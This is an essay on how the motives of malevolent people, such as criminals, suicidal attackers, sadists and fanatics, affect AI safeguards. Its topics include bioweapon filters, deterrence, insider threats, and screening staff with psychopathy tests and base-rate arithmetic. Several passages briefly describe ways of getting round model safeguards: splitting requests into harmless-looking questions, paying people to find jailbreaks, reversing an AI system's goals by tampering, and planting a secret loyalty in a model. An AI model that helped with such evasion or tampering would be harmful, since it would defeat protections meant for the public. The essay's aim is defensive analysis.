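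A wrong guess about motive could also do great harm. If a company removed its filters because it had decided that almost nobody wanted to cause a pandemic, it would discover any mistake only after somebody had tried.

### Why include it

But Anthropic lets certain customers use its models without the filters, because scientists who develop vaccines need some of the same information as people who develop weapons. As of February 2026, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 such exemptions. Motive matters again here because somebody has to decide whom to trust with an exemption.

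Filters also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For 11 months, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talked to Anthropic's models and rated their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside firms had vetted them. Anthropic concluded that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less capable kind of would-be weapon maker.

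How bad this was depends on how common the motive is. If one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, there is about a 5% chance that a random group of 50,000 includes at least one such person. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is over 99%. Contractors aren't a random sample, and most would-be killers would not manage to build a weapon. Still, a company can't estimate how many attempts to expect without some idea of how many people would want to make one. In its February report, Anthropic accepts that even a low rate of attempts could add up to a lot of expected harm, but it doesn't say how low it thinks the rate is.

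Sorting people by skill is also becoming less useful. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed teams of experts a year earlier. It concluded that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In its analysis of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones work less well than they did. If AI gives everyone roughly the same skills, attackers will differ mainly in their resources and motives.

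Attackers' motives affect whether they can be deterred. Imagine that 1,000 people are ready to misuse an AI system. Of these, 990 want money and would each do one unit of harm. The other ten want to kill others and die themselves, and would each do 1,000 units. A harsh penalty deters 90% of the first group and none of the second. The number of attacks falls from 1,000 to 109, but the total harm falls only from 10,990 units to 10,099, or about 8%. A filter that blocked 90% of each group would reduce the harm by 90%. A company that counted attacks without considering motives might easily choose the wrong safeguard.

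Motive also affects whether someone would use a weapon after making it. Anthropic describes an attack with a new biological weapon as a chain of unlikely events, in which a well-resourced group tries to make one, succeeds, and then releases it on purpose or by accident. A government that wants to frighten its enemies might make such a weapon without ever intending to release it, while a cult that wants to end the world would make one only to release it.

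People with different motives would want an AI system to do different things, so developers need to test for different harms. The company frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research, which is reasonable if the main danger is a loner who wants to kill everyone or a hostile state. But a sadist might want a model to find out what his victim fears most and use it against her for months. A would-be dictator might want it to identify disloyal officials, or to help him hide a secret loyalty in another AI system. A model that is useless for making weapons could still be very good at these tasks. The EU code's category of harmful manipulation and a similar category that Google DeepMind added in 2025 could cover some of them, but neither was designed with sadists in mind.

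The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A company deciding whether to answer a stranger's question about viruses can't rely on guesses about his character, and with a strict filter it doesn't have to. But the company also has to decide how much risk remains once the filter is installed, what else to test for, and where to spend money on further protection, and those decisions require some assumption about motives. If it doesn't state one, it will probably end up assuming that all malicious people are alike.

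### Which safeguards work against which motives

The table compares four kinds of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Works best against | Works badly against |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Callous people with something to lose | Suicidal attackers and many fanatics |
| Access limits | Loners and small groups | The people who set the limits |
| Information security | Thieves, infiltrators and leakers | Anyone who builds their own AI |
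| Checks on concentrated power | Callous, cruel or fanatical leaders | Outsiders acting alone |

Deterrence suits profit-seeking criminals, who in the formal model give up once they expect to lose more than they gain. Companies can increase the expected loss by banning accounts and passing evidence to the police. But a penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught. If a lone criminal's attack now looks much like a spy agency's, the police may find it harder to identify the attacker.

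Access limits don't depend on the attacker fearing anything, so they are the natural defence against people who are ready to die. They probably work best on impulsive attackers, who may give up after a few refusals. A patient attacker can break a project into harmless-looking questions or look for a more permissive model, and a well-funded one can pay people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an attempt to prepare for this. The company wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of hundreds of outside hackers it rewards for finding them. It met this goal in October 2026 and hopes such methods will help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams.

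Information security works against thieves regardless of what they or their buyers want. It could also stop a well-meaning leaker, such as an employee who thinks one company has too much power and tries to put its model on the internet for everyone. It could not stop a company from openly publishing a dangerous model to share the benefits. Preventing that would take a rule about which models are too dangerous to publish.

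Current security is weakest against some of the attackers who matter most. In February 2026, Anthropic thought most attackers would find it difficult to steal its best-protected models, but it made an exception for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. The first group would include a malevolent person with enough self-control to spend years earning his colleagues' trust.

*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists the ways a malevolent person could end up in control of AGI, several of which involve no theft. He might run a company that was already a serious competitor, be a senior employee of someone else's company, or be a politician with the power to give that company orders. Security guards and passwords would not stop him in these cases, because he would have authorised access.

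Buhler also describes someone who reverses the goals of an AI system that promotes people's welfare, instead of trying to give it his own values. The system then tries to make people as badly off as possible. Such an attack might appeal to a spiteful person who wanted to frustrate everyone else and had no particular plan for the world. Developers therefore have to prevent people from tampering with their models as well as copying them.

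Checks on concentrated power are the main defence against malevolent people who already have authority. They restrict what any leader can do, so nobody has to decide whether he is a narcissist, a fanatic or a sadist. Anthropic's policy is unusually direct in recommending such checks. It says that once AI can automate AI research, developers should probably restrict and monitor their own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that none of them can get around the rules on how the company uses its models.

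However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following all such recommendations on its own. It also applies only at the most advanced capability level. An employee with access to an unfiltered model might be able to make a biological weapon well before AI could replace the company's researchers.

Anthropic's plans for itself are less strict. It intends to keep records of all critical work on AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. It lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees. But the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous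 anyway.

These measures would make it harder for a malevolent chief executive to act in secret. They would be much less useful if he could change the monitoring system, or replace the employees who might report him with AI systems that wouldn't. A check on his power has to include people or machines that he can't dismiss, retrain or switch off.

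## Screening people for dangerous traits

Althaus and Baumann proposed in 2020 that psychologists develop tests of malevolence to help keep malevolent people out of the most powerful posts, such as head of government or chief executive. They would also test anyone whose feedback developers use to align very advanced AI, because that person's preferences could affect what the AI does. They compare such screening to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators may interview an applicant's former spouses and neighbours and read the applicant's psychiatric records. Few people would accept that for a routine job, but many do when the stakes are high enough.

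Althaus and Baumann want tests for dangerous traits to be "manipulation-proof", so that a clever person can't pass by lying or putting on an act. According to *What is malevolence?*, no such test exists yet. Intuition is a poor substitute, since a 2021 study by Olderbak and colleagues found that people were only slightly better than chance at detecting psychopathy in strangers from a first impression.

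A good test for malicious traits might help even when many people already suspect that someone has them. Many people distrusted Hitler before he took power, but his supporters could dismiss their warnings as slander. Althaus and Baumann hope that a test everyone trusted would turn such suspicions into common knowledge. That may be optimistic, since supporters who ignore critical newspapers could also dismiss the psychologists behind the test.

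### Questionnaires and interviews

Questionnaires on dark traits work fairly well in anonymous research, where people have little reason to lie. Job applicants have an obvious reason to lie, and they can easily guess which answer the employer wants when a form asks whether they would like to make some people suffer. *What is malevolence?* calls such surveys "pretty useless" for finding the most malevolent people when a lot is at stake, and adds that people who cheat on them are probably more worrying than those who don't.

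Psychologists have tried to make it harder to fake answers. In a forced-choice questionnaire, for example, an applicant might have to say whether "I can talk people into things" or "I never miss a deadline" describes him better. Neither statement is obviously nicer, so he can't simply pick the one that makes him look kind. But measures that are harder to fake also tend to be noisier, and may predict an individual's behaviour no better than an ordinary questionnaire on which some people lie.

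An interviewer can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with records, but a charming liar may still do well. Some people with malevolent traits say they have fooled even their therapists. Lie detectors don't solve the problem, because they record signs of stress, such as sweating and a faster pulse, which an honest person may show and a calm liar may not. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two lie detector tests while he was spying.

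### Hare's psychopathy checklist

The best-known measure based on interviews is the Psychopathy Checklist, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare originally developed in the 1970s for experiments. An assessor interviews the person, reads his files and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items. The usual threshold for psychopathy in North America is 30 points out of 40.

Eight of the items cover the traits that worry Althaus and Baumann most, such as manipulativeness, callousness and a lack of guilt. Most of the others cover impulsiveness, irresponsibility and crime. Someone who got full marks on the first eight items and zero on the rest would score 16, well short of the threshold of 30. The checklist would therefore miss a ruthless executive who plans carefully and has never been in trouble, even though patience makes such a person more dangerous. A reckless petty criminal could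 reach the threshold with much less callousness.

Checklist scores also depend on who gets caught. In an article by Brice for the University of California, the psychologist Keanan Joyner points out that the police are less likely to detect crimes by members of advantaged groups, which lowers their scores. He gives the example of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, where more than half of the people the police stopped were Black, although Black people were no more likely than white people to be carrying drugs. An AI company that used the checklist might therefore reject a man from a heavily policed neighbourhood and hire an equally callous man from a rich one.

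Joyner and his colleagues prefer a 178-question assessment that measures callousness, impulsiveness and boldness separately. Boldness, a combination of fearlessness and social confidence, could help explain why some psychopaths avoid getting caught. But it is not malevolent in itself. Brice reports that a 2012 study of 42 American presidents linked a similar trait to higher performance ratings and ranked Theodore Roosevelt highest on that trait. An employer who rejected every bold applicant would therefore lose some good leaders.

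Anyone using Hare's Psychopathy Checklist to choose people to control AI should give much more weight to the scores for callousness and manipulation than to the total score. Even those scores wouldn't reveal what a person wants, since no item on the checklist specifically measures enjoyment of other people's pain.

### Colleagues and life history

Other people's reports about a candidate are harder to fake than the candidate's own. In a 2010 study by Babiak and colleagues, corporate psychopaths got poor reviews from subordinates but sometimes high ratings from their bosses. An assessor should therefore talk to people who once worked under the candidate, preferably people whose careers no longer depend on him. The method is weakest for people who already have power, because subordinates may expect a chief executive to identify and punish his critics. Althaus and Baumann warn that a malevolent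 person could also charm, bribe or manipulate his referees.

A candidate's life history is much harder to fake than a one-hour interview, because he would have to treat every employee, business partner and former girlfriend decently for 20 years. A background check can also reveal motives that a personality test would miss, for example by finding a history of supporting violent movements. But somebody has to have noticed the bad behaviour and be willing to talk about it, and a malevolent person with enough self-control may leave little to find.

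Some police forces test their officers in secret. An investigator might hand in a wallet full of cash and see whether the officer records all of it. An AI company could leave a fake password to a restricted model where an employee would find it. This would catch people who can't resist a small temptation. It would probably not catch someone who is waiting for a chance to take over the company, because he would have no reason to risk his career for a smaller gain.

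### Bodily responses and brain scans

Althaus and Baumann think brain measurements might be especially hard to manipulate. A scanner might one day show whether someone feels distress, or even pleasure, at seeing a person in pain. One simpler method records how much people's pupils widen at upsetting pictures, which they can't directly control. Another records how hard people blink at a sudden noise while looking at such pictures.

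Most of these methods look for a missing reaction. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* links both traits to a weaker startle, so startle would be a poor way to tell them apart. Gillespie, Rotshtein and colleagues (2015), in *Psychopathic traits are associated with reduced attention to the eyes*, found that even among non-offenders, men with more psychopathic traits looked less at the eyes of emotional faces. But a candidate who had read the paper could deliberately look at the eyes. Many autistic people also avoid eye contact, and Althaus and Baumann note that autistic people are no more malevolent than anyone else. A surgeon may also react little to the sight of blood after learning to stay calm around it.

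A real difference between groups can still be of little use for judging one person. Suppose that psychopathic people's average response is half a standard deviation weaker than everyone else's. If an assessor picked one person at random from each group, the psychopathic one would have the weaker response only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

To develop a brain test, researchers also need to study known psychopaths, and most of those available are in prison. Althaus and Baumann worry that a test based on prisoners would not work on people who have avoided arrest. In a brain-scan study reported by Big Think, the brains of psychopathic criminals resembled those of many well-functioning people with similar traits, which eases this worry somewhat. But the resemblance also means that a scan might flag many people who have never seriously hurt anyone.

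### What a 90% accurate test would do

Suppose 10,000 people apply for sensitive jobs and 100 of them are dangerous. A test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous people and 90% of the others. It flags 90 of the dangerous people, but also 990 of the 9,900 others, so only about 8% of those it flags are dangerous. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Test | Dangerous people flagged | Others flagged | Share of those flagged who are dangerous | Share of those passing who are dangerous |
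|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 90% accurate | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0.1% |
| Two independent tests, flagging only those who fail both | 81 | 99 | 45% | 0.2% |
| One test that dangerous people have learned to fake | 10 | 990 | 1% | 1% |

Someone flagged by the first test would probably be harmless, so it would be unfair to brand them as malevolent. The test could still be useful for hiring, because only about 0.1% of the applicants who pass are dangerous, compared with 1% of all applicants. An employer with plenty of good applicants could choose from those who pass, or investigate the 1,080 people flagged instead of all 10,000.

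A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. In practice they often wouldn't be, because someone who charms an interviewer has probably charmed his colleagues too. In the last row, dangerous people have learned to answer like everyone else, so the test is useless. If they had learned to answer better than everyone else, the group that passed would contain a slightly higher share of dangerous people than the original applicants did.

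In 2003 the US National Academies calculated how lie detectors would perform on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people. The results are even worse for very rare motives. If one person in a million wanted to kill everyone, a 90% accurate test of 10,000 people would flag about 1,000 of them, and almost certainly none would have the motive.

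### Nuclear weapons and dangerous germs

The United States already screens the people who work with its nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers duties involving the weapons, their command systems and the material inside them (ClearanceJobs, 2025). Staff must be mentally stable, alert, competent and reliable. The Department of Energy runs a closely related program.

GAO, the US government's auditing agency, described a two-stage process for screening people who work with nuclear weapons. Before starting work, candidates go through a security investigation, a medical screening, an interview and, if necessary, a psychological evaluation. The programme then keeps evaluating them for as long as they have the job, and supervisors and fellow workers must report worrying changes, such as heavy drinking. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*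 (2015) requires these procedures.

The programme wasn't designed to measure malevolence. It presumes that people are reliable unless someone finds evidence to the contrary, so a calm, sober and competent sadist might pass. It doesn't guarantee honesty either. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of its missile-launch officers had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests. No American has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but screening isn't the only possible reason, because the weapons also have locks and the military doesn't let anyone handle them alone.

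It also leaves out the person who can order their use. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

American laboratories have to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to the most dangerous germs, and keep assessing them afterwards. Government advisers had considered stricter national rules in 2009, after the anthrax letters, but found too little evidence that such programmes stop insiders to justify the burden on research. The case of Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the letters, suggests that simple checks can matter more than sophisticated tests. The experts who reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from his job. That history was available, but nobody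 with the power to remove him had followed it up.

### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies have begun to take the risk from insiders more seriously, mainly because of spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Anthropic says it uses strict vetting, limits on access and insider-risk monitoring. It has also warned investors that people have applied for its jobs under false identities.

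The number of people doing this work seems to be growing fast. According to Revelio Labs figures cited in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Anthropic advertised 33 jobs related to insider threats in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI advertised 22, up from nine. OpenAI had recently found a recording device in an executive meeting room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

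None of these reports mentions a test for callousness or sadism. Such a test could miss spies, who may be kind people acting out of patriotism. A sadist may pass identity and reference checks, and financial checks could reveal a bribe but not a willingness to hurt people without being paid. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers are calling for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. These controls would help against both spies and sadists.

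Huxiu mentions security officers who recommend checking candidates' finances and social lives, and even using lie detectors. Since 1988, American law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants. Employers also can't give applicants a medical examination before offering them a job, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that a psychiatric questionnaire given to staff seeking promotion counted as a medical examination.

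Companies also tend not to vet their top leaders. According to Huxiu, security teams have no veto, and about 90% of companies ignore the risk that their executives have been compromised. A company that can examine only a few people thoroughly should have outsiders examine its leaders first, because leaders can misuse a model without having to steal it.

### Objections

Labelling people as malevolent may do harm even if the label is accurate. *What is malevolence?* argues that demonising people with dark traits makes these traits harder to find, because people become more reluctant to admit having them or to suspect them in a friend. Some people with dark traits also find it easier to behave well when others treat them with respect. An employer could avoid some of the stigma by keeping results private and treating them as probabilities. A board that thought a candidate had a 30% chance of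 being highly malevolent could give the job to someone else without publicly labelling the candidate as malevolent.

Another objection is that it is unfair to reject people for traits they didn't choose and may never have acted on. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for intelligence, which people don't choose either. This reply is more convincing for a few candidates for enormous power than for every programmer, since nobody has a right to run an AI company. Relying on evidence of how candidates have treated people would partly answer the objection, because they had some control over that. Althaus and Baumann also worry that accepting such tests for leaders could make personality testing more common everywhere.

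Governments could abuse the tests. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed healthy dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals, and Althaus and Baumann fear that a government might label its opponents psychopaths in the same way. Assessors may also be biased without meaning to be. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic experts to score the same offenders. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on Hare's checklist than those who believed they were working for the defence. An assessor paid by a chief executive might similarly give that executive's critics higher scores.

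A company could use a confidential malevolence score as a pretext for getting rid of a critic. Companies and their staff already disagree about who is trustworthy. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", while they accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns, and no personality test was involved. Independent assessors, published rules and a right of appeal would make such misuse harder, as would testing only at fixed times, such as before a promotion, so that nobody could order a test during a dispute.

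Screening might also make people careless. A board whose chief executive had passed every test might see less need to monitor him. But he could have faked the results, or could become vengeful years later after a betrayal. He might also be a fanatic, whom a test for callousness could miss. The nuclear programme keeps evaluating people and never leaves one person alone with a weapon, however good his record. An AI company could similarly require two people to approve any access to its most dangerous models.

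Talking about these motives could spread them. Some mass shooters have studied and imitated earlier ones, and a vivid account of what a sadist could do with AI might give somebody ideas. Althaus and Baumann accept a similar risk when they discuss selecting embryos against malevolent traits. They warn that even raising the idea might inspire misuse, such as a regime trying to breed out rebelliousness by calling it "antisocial". Publishing the details of a test would also teach people how to beat it, but keeping them secret would prevent outside researchers from checking whether it works.

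Saying nothing about these traits also carries risks, because colleagues who have never heard of a patient, controlled psychopath are less likely to recognise one. Most of what they need to know is not dangerous. A company can teach its staff how manipulative people treat their subordinates, and let outside researchers examine its tests in confidence, without publishing a list of cruel things that someone could do with its models.
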